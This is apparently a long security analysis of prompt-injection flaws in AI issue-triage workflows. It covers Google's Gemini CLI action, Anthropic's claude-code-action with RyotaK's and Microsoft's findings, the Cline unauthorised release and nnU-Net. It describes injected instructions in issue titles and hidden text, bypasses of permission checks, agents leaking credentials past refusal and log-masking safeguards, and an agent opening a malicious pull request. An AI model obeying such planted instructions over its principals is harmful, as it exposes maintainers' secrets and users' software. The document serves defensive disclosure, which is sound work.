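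Wang and colleagues urged Google to build access controls into the action. Google responded by adding the concern to its guidance. Google's *Gemini-CLI Specific GitHub Actions (GHA) Trust Guidance* asks maintainers to decide first whether a workflow handles untrusted data, which includes issues and pull requests from people who are not collaborators. If it does, they should:

- give the workflow token and other credentials as few permissions as possible
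- prefer reviews that a maintainer starts deliberately, and avoid running them on forks
- limit the agent to a few tools, preferably ones that only read and search files

This is good advice, but whoever copies the file has to carry it out. The last step is also easy to misunderstand. After securing the workflow, maintainers are supposed to set a variable declaring that they trust the folder it runs in, which lets Gemini CLI load settings from that folder. Google set this variable in all its example workflows, including the one for scheduled triage. Someone who copies an example and later gives the agent more tools will still have the variable set, even though the file no longer meets the conditions for setting it.

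The guidance and the examples also use slightly different names for the variable. Small naming differences can matter, and within weeks a different setting with an outdated name had left workflows unprotected.

### The April advisory

On 24 April 2026, Google published a security advisory for Gemini CLI and its action, with the maximum severity score of 10. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes the two faults that the advisory covers.

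First, when Gemini CLI ran in an automated workflow, it automatically trusted the project folder. If the folder held files from a stranger's pull request, settings hidden among them could run code on the machine. Second, in the mode that automatically approves every tool call, Gemini CLI ignored detailed limits on shell commands, so a maintainer who allowed one harmless command could unknowingly allow all of them. Google's triage workflows used this mode, so the control Google advertised at launch had not restricted their agents.

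Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security was among those who reported the problem. Pillar, like Aikido, sells products for securing such workflows. *My Agentic Trust Issues* (Lisichkin, 2026) traces the spread of the weak triage pattern to Google's example templates and best-practices page, and counts at least eight Google repositories besides Gemini CLI's with the same workflow. In one of them, `google/draco`, a test issue publicly exposed real credentials. Pillar blanked the issue and alerted Google, which acknowledged the report the same day.

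Pillar then examined what an attacker could have done to Gemini CLI itself. As in the scheduled example, the workflow kept its token away from the agent's step, but an earlier step had left a copy on the machine's disk. The token also had more permissions than labelling requires. Pillar reconstructed the setup inside its own organisation and showed that these settings could let an outsider change the project's main branch, and so the software its users install. Because Pillar had loosened the model's instructions for this test, the result is better evidence of the possible damage than of the likelihood of an attack. The `google/draco` test is better evidence that the injection could work.

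Google fixed both faults in Gemini CLI 0.39.1 and version 0.1.22 of the action. The action normally runs the newest Gemini CLI, so workflows with default settings received the fix automatically, but maintainers who had pinned an older version had to update their workflows themselves. Google told all users to review their workflows. Some workflows would stop loading their settings until the maintainer declared the folder trusted, and others might fail silently because the limits on commands now applied.

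The flaw received a CVE number only on 24 June. Its catalogue entry, Google Cloud's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026), describes the folder fault but not the fault in the command limits. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had recorded no exploitation by that date.

### An old setting name and a later advisory

The April fix missed workflows that listed the agent's tools under an older setting name. Gemini CLI no longer read that name, so it allowed every tool when automatic approval was on. *A WIF Of Fresh Access* (Lisichkin, 2026) reports that the triage workflow in Gemini CLI's own repository used the outdated name. The first version of Google's trust guidance also used it in two sample lists for maintainers to copy, including one recommended for untrusted data. Google deleted both samples when it revised the examples, but anyone who had already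 copied one could have had a list that had no effect.

Lisichkin also found a fault in a script that Google supplied for connecting workflows to its cloud service, a method Google promoted as safer than storing a permanent key. The script let the workflow's account act as any other account in the same cloud project, including more powerful ones. In a test copy, again with loosened instructions, Pillar showed that a submitted issue could lead to control over much of the project's cloud resources.

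Pillar reported these problems on 11 June 2026. Google made its first fixes by 17 June and confirmed on 14 August that it had resolved the issue. It tightened the limits on tools, stopped the agent from reading the credential file and narrowed the permission that the script grants. Google said its exposed cloud project was a sandbox used only for triage. A research group that keeps data or computing credit in the same cloud project as its triage agent would have more to lose. Updating the script does not withdraw permissions that the older version granted, so open source projects that ran that version need to check their cloud settings as well as their workflow files.

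Another critical advisory appeared in September. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-13745* (2026) classifies the flaw as a failure to validate input in Gemini CLI and as a form of command injection. It is unclear whether the flaw has been fixed or how it affects the action. Maintainers who have pinned Gemini CLI to a particular version have the most reason to follow this advisory.

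## Anthropic's example triage workflow and its permission check

Anthropic built a permission check into claude-code-action, whereas Google had left maintainers to write their own. In January 2026, RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, reported that the check had a flaw that let some outsiders through and that Anthropic's official example for issue triage switched the check off.

### What the check protects

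The action has two modes. In interactive mode, Claude waits until somebody mentions it in an issue or pull request, then does what they ask. In automation mode, the workflow file contains the prompt, and Claude starts as soon as the triggering event occurs. In both modes, an outsider may write an issue, but only someone with write access to the repository is meant to be able to start Claude working on it.

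This matters because a run can have more access than its workflow file shows. Most maintainers who set up the action install the Claude GitHub App, an automated account through which Claude works on the repository. Unless the maintainer supplies another token, the action obtains one belonging to this app, which can change code, issues and pull requests. The workflow file created by Anthropic's setup gives the workflow token only read access to all three, so a maintainer who checks its `permissions` block could wrongly conclude that Claude cannot change them.

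The app also has more permissions than the action needs. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions*, the action relies on write access to code, issues and pull requests, but the app requests other permissions too, including permission to change workflow files, because other Anthropic products share it. GitHub doesn't let maintainers accept only some of an app's permissions. A project can create its own app with only the three permissions the action needs, but few volunteers will do this when the standard app takes a minute to install.

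### A check that trusted every app

*Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) describes the flaw in the permission check. The action checked with GitHub that a human account had write access before starting a run, but it started runs for GitHub Apps without this check. Anyone can register an app, and GitHub lets apps open issues in public repositories that have never installed them. The developers probably overlooked this and assumed that a repository's administrators had installed any app active there.

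In interactive mode, a second check confirmed that the account belonged to a person. Automation mode, which triage workflows use, lacked this check. Maintainers had no reason to suspect the omission, because in November 2025 Anthropic's *Security*, the action's security documentation, stated that by default apps and bots could not trigger the action.

RyotaK showed that an attacker who got past the check could use prompt injection to make Claude disclose credentials from the running workflow, which could lead to write access to the code. Anthropic's own repository for the action ran a similar workflow, so an attacker could have altered the action itself, and the altered code would have reached the projects that depend on it.

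The Hacker News reported that RyotaK had demonstrated this only in test repositories, and that there was no public sign of anyone using it against a real project. RyotaK doesn't give a success rate for the injected instructions, so the tests are good evidence that the route existed but little evidence of how many attempts an attacker would have needed.

Anthropic received the report on 12 January and fixed the flaw within four days by adding the second check to automation mode. In *fix*, ashwin-ant (2026) publicly described the change as a way to stop bots from triggering Claude in rapid succession, which had got some users banned, and didn't mention a vulnerability.

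Companies often keep quiet about a vulnerability until users have had time to update, so the description may have been deliberate. Projects that used the moving `@v1` label received the fix automatically, but the description would have misled maintainers who had pinned an older version, because it presented the change as a minor fix for a problem they didn't have.

The correction also stopped legitimate AI code reviews that a bot triggered in a Linux kernel testing project. The project's developers discovered that they had "unknowingly relied on the bug" and fixed the workflow by naming the bots they wanted to allow.

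The setting they used, `allowed_bots`, can also bring the flaw back. It accepts a list of bot names or an asterisk, which matches every bot. The action does not check the permissions of matching bots, so on a public repository an asterisk can again let in an app that a stranger has registered. A maintainer trying to get rid of the new error message may well try the asterisk first.

### An example that admitted everyone

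RyotaK's second report, on 17 January, concerned a setting that worked as designed. The option `allowed_non_write_users` lists users without write access who may start Claude, and an asterisk allows anyone with a GitHub account to do so. Anthropic's example file, `issue-triage.yml`, used the asterisk.

Anthropic had marked this option as "RISKY" in its documentation before RyotaK reported anything. The documentation and the example compare as follows:

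| | Security documentation | Example triage workflow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Letting in people without write access | "a significant security risk" | Everyone, with a comment that triage requires it |
| Acceptable permissions | Extremely limited, such as changing issues only | Reading code and changing issues |
| Model API key | Not mentioned in the warning | Supplied to the action |

The example roughly followed Anthropic's own warning, but the warning's exception was too permissive. The documentation exempted workflows that can change only issue labels, and the example was such a workflow. It also supplied the temporary workflow token, so Claude did not get the app's token, which has much broader permissions.

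The comment in the example was also correct as far as it went, since triage has to accept strangers' issues. But the maintainer who copied the file saw the setting marked "required" and would have had to read a different document to see it called "risky".

Anthropic used the same setting in the triage workflow of its main Claude Code repository. RyotaK writes that many other repositories inherited it from the example, but doesn't say how many. Cline's triage workflow had a similar setting when an attacker exploited it in February, and nnU-Net, an academic tool for analysing medical images, ran a variant.

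### Why permission to change issues was not harmless

The documentation treated permission to change issues as a safe limit. RyotaK disagreed, for reasons that apply to triage workflows generally.

Anyone who controls the permission can edit or delete existing issues, which may be a small project's only record of its known bugs and past decisions.

Limiting the workflow token also does not protect the model API key, which the action needs in every run. RyotaK considers that reason enough to keep strangers' text out of the workflow.

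Limiting what an agent can change also does not stop it from disclosing information. At the time, the action posted a summary of Claude's work on each workflow run's page. Anyone can read that page in a public repository, so a manipulated agent could reveal information there even if the maintainer had restricted every write permission. The maintainer probably would not have known that information could leak this way.

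RyotaK's last reason is that the triage workflow could put the project's other workflows at risk. The permission check establishes who started a run, but not who wrote everything Claude then reads. Someone with permission to edit issues could alter a maintainer's request, and Claude would treat the altered version as coming from the maintainer. If a repository had both the triage workflow and the standard interactive one, an attacker could therefore use a weakness in the triage workflow to get past the interactive workflow's check and gain access to the code.

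That combination was probably common, since Anthropic's setup installs the interactive workflow. A maintainer who reviewed each file separately might have found nothing alarming.

RyotaK advises against using `allowed_non_write_users` even in a workflow with no obvious way to leak data, and says that RyotaK has reported around 50 ways to bypass Claude Code's permission system. The count is RyotaK's own, and GMO Flatt Security has an interest in such findings because it sells security testing, but Anthropic accepted and paid for the two problems described here. If the count is even roughly right, a project should not rely on that permission system alone to keep a stranger from a valuable credential.

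### The corrections up to April

Anthropic corrected the flaw in the check within days, but fixing the problems around the example took until April because RyotaK kept finding ways past the new protections. Closing the example to outsiders would have defeated its purpose, so most of the changes limited what Claude could access or reveal after an outsider started it.

Anthropic first made the public summary optional, then turned it off by default. It also changed the action to ignore issues and comments edited after the trigger, which closed the route from the triage workflow to the interactive one.

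On 24 February, *Add non-write users check workflow* (OctavianGuzu, 2026) added an automatic warning to the action's own repository. When a proposed change adds or modifies `allowed_non_write_users`, the workflow posts a comment with a request to make sure the option is necessary and a suggestion to contact Anthropic's application security team. This is a sensible precaution for Anthropic's staff, but a project that had copied the example got no warning and had no such team to contact.

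The next day, *Add gh.sh wrapper for gh CLI commands in issue triage workflows* (OctavianGuzu, 2026) made Claude use GitHub's command-line program through a small script that permitted only viewing, listing and searching issues and listing labels. The program has many functions, and even one meant for reading an issue could send information elsewhere.

Claude also reviewed that change and noticed that the example in the documentation would fail for anyone who copied only the workflow. The example called the new script, which was in Anthropic's repository, but did not tell maintainers to copy the script too. The easiest way to repair the broken triage agent would have been to give Claude the unrestricted program again.

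In March, Anthropic began removing credentials, including the model key and cloud credentials, from the programs that Claude starts. This happens automatically in workflows that set `allowed_non_write_users`. Those programs keep the workflow token because triage scripts need it to work with GitHub. The main Claude process keeps the model key so that it can call the model.

A further layer isolates those programs from the rest of the machine, but the step that installs it did not run at first, and Anthropic later fixed it. Maintainers could not have discovered the problem from their workflow files.

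The fixes were complete in v1.0.94, and RyotaK published the findings on 1 June. Anthropic rated the vulnerabilities 7.8 out of 10 and paid a bounty of $3,800, plus $1,000 for bypasses of its fixes. RyotaK argues that rewards for this kind of research are too low, given how many projects one compromised action could affect. The sum does look modest for several months of intermittent work on an action that tens of thousands of workflow files use.

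### What Microsoft found next

In June 2026, Microsoft reported that the removal of credentials covered the programs Claude started but not the tool Claude uses to read files. That tool runs inside the main Claude process, which still had the model key.

Microsoft tested this in a lab workflow that admitted people without write access, so Anthropic's new protection was active. An injected instruction led Claude to read the key. Claude often refuses to disclose anything it recognises as a credential, and GitHub hides recognised credentials in its logs, but Microsoft's test got past both safeguards. Other credentials on the machine might have leaked too. Whether a stranger could then collect them depended on the workflow's other tools and settings.

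Microsoft reported the problem on 29 April, and Anthropic fixed it on 5 May in Claude Code 2.1.128 by preventing the tool from reading certain sensitive system files. Each release of the action comes with a specific version of Claude Code. RyotaK's last rounds ended in April, before this fix, so a project that pinned the action to v1.0.94 and has not updated it since probably still lacks the fix.

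An AI model examined the running system from outside for an hour and found nothing useful. Microsoft's researchers then gave it the source code, directed its analysis and tested its ideas, and together they found the gap. Much of that code is public, so attackers can use the same method.

Microsoft had started investigating because it was already seeing injection attempts against several vendors' AI workflows in public repositories. In one attempt, the instructions were in a part of an issue that GitHub doesn't display, so a maintainer reading the page would have seen an ordinary issue while the model also received the hidden text.

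Another attempt took place in a fork of a large open source documentation project. The fork's workflow let an AI agent search and read files and propose changes whenever someone opened an issue. Somebody disguised an attack as a feature request, and the agent opened a pull request that would have added hidden code to a documentation page. If a maintainer or an automatic process had merged it, the code could have stolen site visitors' login sessions.

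Microsoft believes the person was using the fork to test what worked before trying it elsewhere. This is evidence that the person successfully manipulated the agent, but Microsoft doesn't report that anyone merged the change, so there are no known victims. It also shows the value of having a person approve changes, provided they read them closely enough to notice something deliberately hidden.

Microsoft mainly recommends avoiding what is essentially Willison's "lethal trifecta", with the ability to change things counted alongside external communication. Anthropic's triage example is hard to reconcile with that advice because the workflow has to read strangers' issues and change labels, and the action needs a model key. A maintainer who wants to keep such a workflow can at least follow Microsoft's easier advice to use a separate key for each workflow and watch for unusual use.

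### A flaw that a permission check could not stop

CVE-2026-47751 affected the same action but is a different flaw from RyotaK's. When Claude worked on a pull request, the action downloaded the contributor's branch and loaded a configuration file from it. That file could name additional programs for Claude to use, and the action started them without requiring approval. A stranger could therefore run code on the machine and access the workflow's secrets.

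The check on who started the run offered little protection here, because an authorized maintainer who asked Claude to review a stranger's pull request would trigger the stranger's code. Gemini CLI's automatic trust in project folders was a similar mistake.

The CVE Program's *CVE-2026-47751* (2026) lists v1.0.74 as the fixed version, which takes the configuration from the project's own branch. The GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-8q5r-mmjf-575q* (2026) rates the flaw 5.3 (medium) and recommends updating only for projects that had pinned an affected version.

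The security company Tenable reported what appears to be the same flaw on 12 February. According to Tenable's *Anthropic Claude Code Action Runner Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), an automated system at HackerOne, which handles Anthropic's vulnerability reports, first dismissed the report as a configuration issue. Anthropic reopened it the same day, rated the flaw low severity and later raised the rating to medium. Tenable gives v1.0.78 as the fixed version, but the discrepancy doesn't affect projects that have updated to v1.0.94.

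The dismissal shows how hard it can be to decide who is at fault for such a weakness. Tenable had the expertise to object and the patience to follow the report for six weeks. A volunteer who noticed something odd in a workflow and received the same answer might reasonably have stopped pursuing it.

### The defaults and the example since then

In November 2026, Anthropic's documentation described both checks as standard in both modes. On issue and pull request events, the person who triggers the run must have write access, and on every event the action rejects bots the maintainer has not listed. Scheduled runs skip the write-access check because no user triggers them. In automation mode with an ordinary written prompt, Claude has no shell or GitHub access until the maintainer grants it the necessary tools.

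These defaults protect a new project reasonably well if the maintainer doesn't change them, but they apply only to `claude-code-action`. Anthropic also publishes a simpler component, `claude-code-base-action`, which does not check permissions, and the similar names make it easy to assume that it does.

The triage exception survived. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Security* still called `allowed_non_write_users` risky and still gave issue labelling as an acceptable use. The advice around it had become much more specific:

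- supply the temporary workflow token, and never a personal access token, which stays the same between runs and could leak a piece at a time
- give Claude only the tools that the task requires
- keep permissions minimal and check everything Claude produces

Anthropic acknowledges there that its technical protections reduce the risk of prompt injection without eliminating it. Anthropic and RyotaK both regard the setting as dangerous, and now differ mainly on whether a carefully restricted triage workflow is worth the remaining risk. It may be worth it for a project whose repository holds no publishing token and whose model key has a low spending limit. I would not say the same of a project that publishes releases from the same repository, because a mistake there could affect its users.

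None of the examples on the main documentation page is a triage workflow. The page mentions the option without the warning, although it links to the security page. In August, Anthropic still listed issue triage among the action's complete working examples. RyotaK's account of the corrections doesn't include one that stopped outsiders from triggering the triage example, so maintainers should look for the asterisk in their copies, even recent ones.

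Anthropic has also had to keep repairing the protections. In June, it fixed a fault that could turn permission for one shell command into permission for all of them, much as Gemini CLI had done. In August, it fixed another that made every shell command fail in workflows using `allowed_non_write_users` on GitHub's machines. The second fault was safe in itself, but the action lets maintainers switch off the credential protection, and one whose triage had stopped working might have done so to get it running again.

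That same month, Anthropic confirmed another gap in the action's controls and rated it 7.5. Jha's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* reports no confirmed fix by 24 August.

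## The unauthorised Cline release of February 2026

For seven weeks, the maintainers of Cline, an open source AI coding tool, used Anthropic's action to triage its issues. On 17 February 2026, eight days after they removed the agent, someone used a stolen token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline. The token very likely leaked because of the triage workflow, although that workflow never held it.

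A company, Cline Bot Inc., runs Cline, and the project is not under-resourced. The investment firm Emergence Capital led a $27 million funding round for it, and AI Engineer, a site that collects conference talks for developers, puts the total funding Cline announced in 2025 at $32 million. But the settings that failed were in the kind of workflow file that volunteers copy.

### More tools than triage needs

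The maintainers added the workflow on 21 December 2025 to give new issues a first response without taking up their own time. Security researcher Adnan Khan found the weakness within days. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) describes a workflow that anyone with a GitHub account could start, because it used the same permissive setting as Anthropic's triage example. The workflow inserted the issue's title directly into the prompt. The agent could also run shell commands, change files and fetch web pages, although triage requires little more than reading files and editing issues.

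Khan tested the weakness on a separate copy of the repository, using their own model key. Claude followed the instructions in the issue title in every attempt, but Khan doesn't give the number of attempts, so this doesn't establish a success rate. The workflow used Claude Opus 4.5, then a recent model, so the problem wasn't caused by an outdated model.

The maintainers had restricted the workflow token, and the model API key was the only stored secret the agent could access directly. A reviewer of the workflow file could reasonably have concluded that the worst outcome was a large bill from Anthropic.

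Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) advises projects never to paste an outsider's text directly into a prompt. Following this advice would have helped Cline only a little, because the agent would still have read the issue. Removing the agent's shell access would have helped much more.

### How triage could affect a release

GitHub workflows that run on a project's main branch share a cache. Khan points out that any of them can read from and write to it, even if the workflow's file never mentions a cache. Cline published a test version every night through a workflow that held the publishing tokens and reused files from the cache. Someone who controlled the triage job could therefore influence files that the nightly job would later use while it had access to the tokens.

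Neither workflow file shows this connection, because the triage file contains no publishing token and the nightly file does not involve issues or AI.

Production releases went through another workflow, which did not use the cache. Cline told Khan that production releases also needed a maintainer's approval, and that this had reduced the exposure. It would have done so if the test credentials had been good only for test versions, but they had the same authority as the production ones:

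- The VS Code Marketplace and Open VSX, two registries for code editor extensions, tie a publishing token to the publisher, and Cline used one publisher for both its test and production extensions.
- npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, can tie a token to one package, but Cline released test and production versions of its command-line program under the same package name.

The approval step controlled who could run the production workflow, but someone with a token from the nightly workflow could bypass it by uploading a release directly to the registry.

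### Thirty-nine days without an answer

On 1 January 2026, Khan reported the weakness through GitHub's private reporting feature and by email to the security address on Cline's website. Khan wrote to one of Cline's developers on 8 January, after another researcher had raised the matter in Cline's chat, and sent the chief executive a direct message on 18 January. Khan emailed a last time on 7 February and received only a ticket number.

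Khan published the findings on 9 February. Cline fixed the weakness within about 30 minutes, according to Snyk. It removed the AI workflows, stopped using the cache in workflows with publishing credentials, and began replacing the credentials. So the repair was easy, and the five-week delay happened because nobody acted on the reports. Cline later told Khan that "our response time to your initial report was unacceptable."

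A faster response to Khan's first report would probably have prevented the unauthorised release. The first known attempt by a stranger to exploit the workflow came on 28 January, almost four weeks after that report.

### The wrong token

On 10 February, an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to have npm and Open VSX credentials for Cline that still worked. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied the next day that it had replaced all its publishing credentials and that the old ones were no longer valid.

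Cline had also checked every release published between 21 December and 9 February. The extensions matched the releases in its repository, and all 41 npm versions matched the source code. Cline told Khan that users did not need to do anything. The audit was thorough and showed that nobody had yet published anything with a stolen token, but it could not show whether someone had one, which was the question in the anonymous email.

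After the unauthorised release, Cline wrote to Khan again to explain that on 9 February it had deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. According to Snyk's timeline, Cline replaced its credentials a second time on 11 February, after being warned. But in its own correction, Cline regretted "treating our rotation as complete" when it should have investigated, so it more likely relied on its work from 9 February.

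A mistake like this is easy to make when a registry account holds several tokens with similar names. Maintainers can catch it with a simple check of which tokens are still active or whether the old one still works.

### What version 2.3.0 did

The unauthorised version, 2.3.0, appeared on npm at 3:26 am Pacific time on 17 February. Cline's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), describes one change, an added instruction that installed OpenClaw on the user's computer. OpenClaw is an open source AI agent that can run commands and work with files for its owner. The Cline program itself was identical to the previous version.

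StepSecurity, a company that monitors package releases, flagged the new version, 2.3.0, 14 minutes after it appeared. Cline published a corrected version at 11:23 am and marked 2.3.0 as deprecated at 11:30, which warns people against installing it. By then, 2.3.0 had been available for about eight hours, most of them before the working day began in California.

The incident did not involve Cline's extensions for VS Code and JetBrains editors, which had far more users than the command-line program, with some five million installs by early 2026. Many editors update extensions automatically, so an unauthorised extension release could have spread widely. Cline reported no evidence that user data had been exposed, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*.

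The usual figure for the damage, about 4,000 downloads, comes from StepSecurity's Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*. It is plausible, since *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026) gives 418,545 downloads for the month up to that day, or roughly 4,650 in an average eight hours. But this is not a count of people affected, because automated build systems also fetch packages and one machine may fetch the same version repeatedly. The download count therefore can't support the statement by Krebs on Security (2026) that "thousands of systems" had a rogue OpenClaw with full access. The release did reach some real computers, as Microsoft saw a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day (The Hacker News, 2026).

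Security companies disagreed about how dangerous this was. Likhith stresses that OpenClaw normally runs in the background, survives a restart and can reach a user's credentials. Plate, of Endor Labs, points out that version 2.3.0 installed OpenClaw without starting that background service, and compares the incident to a prank. Plate's description is more specific to this release. Likhith also mentions a critical flaw in OpenClaw, but by Likhith's own account it affects only versions from before 29 January, and the unauthorised release fetched the newest version.

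They also gave users conflicting advice. Plate saw no need to replace passwords and keys, while Snyk recommended replacing any that were accessible on an affected machine. Plate's advice seems sufficient for someone who found that OpenClaw was installed but had never run, but a user who can't tell whether it ran has more reason to follow Snyk's.

Cline's advisory rates the severity as low, but OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), an entry in a list of malicious packages, classes the same version as malicious code. The low rating is fair for what this release did to users, but it would understate the seriousness of the token theft, because the thief could have used the same token to deliver a program that stole passwords.

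### How strong the link to the triage agent is

Many accounts state as fact that the token leaked through the triage workflow, including Snyk's and that of Krebs on Security, which relied on a security firm's description. The Hacker News wrote that nobody knew who was behind the release, but also that Khan's scenario was "exactly what happened". The AI Incident Database qualifies the claim with "reportedly". Cline's advisory attributes the release to a compromised token but doesn't explain how someone obtained it.

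Most of the evidence comes from two people. One of them, Khan, had been watching Cline's public workflow runs since reporting the weakness. Between 31 January and 3 February, several nightly release runs failed in an unusual way, which suggested that someone had tampered with the cache, perhaps using a tool that Khan had published. Khan called the triage workflow the most obvious way in, but wrote that it was unclear whether the intruder had used it.

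Michael Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, then identified a likely first step in the attack, a deleted issue that he recovered from an archive of public GitHub activity. An account with a name resembling GitHub's own automation had opened the issue on 28 January, with injected instructions in the title, and closed it about five minutes later. The account kept opening and closing issues until 31 January, the day the unusual failures Khan reported began, so the two sets of traces fit together well.

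Bargury claims high confidence that this account stole the credentials and later published the release. The evidence is convincing that the account attempted the theft, but less convincing that it succeeded or published the release. The time Bargury gives for the theft is when the issue appeared, before the nightly workflow could have exposed anything. The files that the injected instructions relied on were gone, and Bargury shows no direct link between the account and the npm upload three weeks later.

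Bargury also worked very fast. An AI tool called Raptor produced the first findings in five minutes. The earlier version of the investigation, *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline’s Supply-Chain Compromise*, had to be updated after Khan identified two of the accounts in it as Khan's own. The final report is also inconsistent about whether one of the deleted files was recovered. None of this undermines the archived issue, which others can look up.

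On this evidence, the attacker very likely got in through the triage workflow. The token could still have leaked from a developer's computer or another workflow. A log of the token leaving the nightly job would settle the question, but none of these accounts includes one.

Snyk wrote that an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after Khan disclosed it, but the vulnerable workflow was gone by then. If the token leaked through this flaw, it leaked before the fix, and publication didn't cause the theft. Khan's testing may have accidentally contributed. Khan tested on a public copy of the repository, and Bargury found that the title of the 28 January issue closely followed those tests. Khan denies overtly testing Cline's own repository.

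It remains unclear why anyone would steal such a valuable token and use it to install OpenClaw. A reader of LWN, a news site about Linux and open source, observed that the added instruction could have installed anything, including a program for controlling the computer remotely. Bargury suspects that a bug hunter did it to make a point, partly because the same account had just probed a test repository that the software company New Relic had set up for bug hunters. The anonymous email to Khan would fit that explanation, but nobody has identified the sender.

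### Keeping triage away from release credentials

Khan and Plate recommend changes that would each have interrupted the likely course of events at a different point:

| Change | What it prevents | Cost to a small project |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Let the triage agent only read files and use the issue functions it needs | A stranger running commands through the agent | Some time spent finding out which functions those are |
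| Use no cache in workflows that hold publishing credentials | Files from another job ending up in a release | Releases that take a few minutes longer |
| Publish test versions under a separate package name and account | A test credential publishing a production release | A second package and account to look after |
| Turn on trusted publishing and switch off ordinary tokens | Someone using a stolen token weeks later | Setting it up once |

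With trusted publishing, the registry accepts releases from a named workflow and gives it a short-lived credential, so the project doesn't need a permanent token that could be stolen. According to Cline's advisory, the project adopted this method after the incident, but Plate and Likhith saw signs in the package records that Cline was already using it. Likhith's claim that all earlier legitimate releases had used it is probably too strong, because Khan had found an npm token in the nightly workflow. If Cline had enabled trusted publishing before the incident, it had also left token-based publishing enabled, and the intruder used that.

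Plate therefore tells maintainers to switch off token publishing as well as turn on the replacement. npm recommends this too, but a maintainer can easily miss it because releases work without that step.

The Cline case shows that trusted publishing, which protects against a token being stolen and used later, does not protect a release job that is running an outsider's code. That code could publish while the job's temporary credential is valid. A project that adopts trusted publishing therefore still has to keep the cache out of its releases.

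Removing the cache from the release workflow is probably the best first step for a volunteer. It usually means deleting a few lines, and a small package may build almost as quickly without it. The separate account for test versions matters less, since many small projects don't publish test versions.

### What volunteers can learn from a company's mistake

The Cline case shows that a funded company with a security address and a security compliance page can overlook five messages from a researcher who had found a serious flaw. It is poor evidence that volunteers are careless, because everyone who made these mistakes had a company's backing. It is also a single case, so it can't show how often triage agents lead to stolen credentials.

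A volunteer project might have done better in some respects. A maintainer who created every token is less likely to delete the wrong one, and a report is less likely to get lost in a project with a single inbox. But a sole maintainer may also be away for a month. Khan's first report arrived on New Year's Day, and the unauthorised release came out in the middle of the night in California, when a sole maintainer might not have been available.

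Cline also had help that a small project can't count on. Khan kept writing for five weeks while checking the workflow runs. Several security companies examined the bad release within days, no doubt partly because Cline was well known. A package with a few hundred users may get one report from a stranger and no reminder. Its maintainer can at least turn on GitHub's private reporting and have the notifications sent to an address they read.

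## nnU-Net and other academic and small projects

Researchers use nnU-Net to mark out organs, tumours and other structures in medical scans. It adapts itself to each new set of images, so a hospital research group can train a model without designing one from scratch. According to Helmholtz's *nnU-Net*, two German research groups develop and maintain it, one at the German Cancer Research Center and one at Helmholtz Imaging.

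In June 2025, ecosyste.ms, a site that indexes open source repositories, counted 312 open issues in the project. The maintainers set up a workflow that ran Claude on every new issue, and Wang and colleagues later reported a weakness in it.

### A guest list that named every guest

nnU-Net's workflow used Anthropic's action, whose `allowed_non_write_users` setting lists the users without write access who may start Claude. Anthropic's triage example set this to an asterisk, while nnU-Net's file used a placeholder for the username of whoever had opened the issue.

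This lets anyone who opens an issue pass the check, as an asterisk would, even though the list of exceptions only ever contains one person. GitHub fills in the placeholder again for every run, with the username of whoever triggered it. If a stranger with the username dana opens an issue, GitHub starts the workflow and puts "dana" on the list. Because dana has no write access, the action checks the list, finds dana there and starts Claude.

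NVD's *CVE-2026-44246 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a workflow that started when someone opened an issue. The person who started it was always the issue's author, so the setting kept no one out. If comments had also started the workflow, the setting would have let the issue's author start Claude but blocked other outsiders who commented.

It isn't known where the file came from. It has the same name as Anthropic's example, `issue-triage.yml`, and uses the same action for the same job. A maintainer may have adapted the example and replaced the asterisk to try to make it safer. But the name is an obvious choice, and the maintainer could also have started from the documentation, another project's workflow or a coding assistant's suggestion.

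A simple scanner can miss this setting. sisaku-security's *AI Action Unrestricted Trigger Rule* describes a check that flags `allowed_non_write_users` only when its value is an asterisk, so nnU-Net's version would presumably pass. The same page advises maintainers to treat any workflow that starts on new issues as open to the public, whatever the setting's value. That advice applies to nnU-Net, but a maintainer who only ran the check would not see it.

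### What a stranger could have done

The workflow put the issue's title and body directly into Claude's prompt. Claude could run commands and had permission to comment on the issue and change its labels. A stranger who manipulated Claude could have mislabelled a report or posted a comment that appeared to come from the project.

The published description gives no sign that Claude could change nnU-Net's code or releases, so this was not a way to tamper with anyone's scans. A false comment could still do some harm, because people who open issues often want technical help and may trust an answer from the project's own automation.

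It is less clear whether Claude could also run other commands or read files. The description doesn't mention the model API key, which Claude read in Microsoft's lab test, so the exposure may have gone somewhat beyond comments and labels.

The flaw received a CVE number, CVE-2026-44246, and a severity score of 7.2 out of 10, which counts as high. MITRE's *CVE-2026-44246* (2026), the official catalogue entry, rates the flaw as easy to exploit, with no help needed from a victim, but rates its effects on confidentiality and integrity as low. The high score therefore reflects how easily a stranger could reach the agent more than the damage the agent could do.

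For comparison, the flaw in Anthropic's action that let a stranger's pull request run code and reach secrets scored 5.3, lower than the flaw involving nnU-Net's labels. Different people rate different flaws, so the scores may not be a reliable guide to which flaw a maintainer should fix first.

There is no known attack on nnU-Net's workflow, but the evidence is thin because the available checks were made within a day of the flaw becoming public on 12 May 2026. On 12 May, the flaw was not in the catalogue of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-44246* (2026). On 13 May, CISA recorded that a proof of concept existed, but no active exploitation. The maintainers are in the best position to know, since they can look through old issues for odd replies from Claude.

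### Why "fixed in 2.4.1" can mislead

The catalogue entry lists nnU-Net 2.4.1 as the fixed version. That information helps nobody here, although for most vulnerabilities users need it to know which update to install.

Researchers install the nnU-Net package on their own computers. The triage workflow is a file in the project's repository, and GitHub runs it on a separate machine when somebody opens an issue. Installing or updating the package doesn't start or change the workflow. Only the maintainers could fix the weakness, by editing or removing the file.

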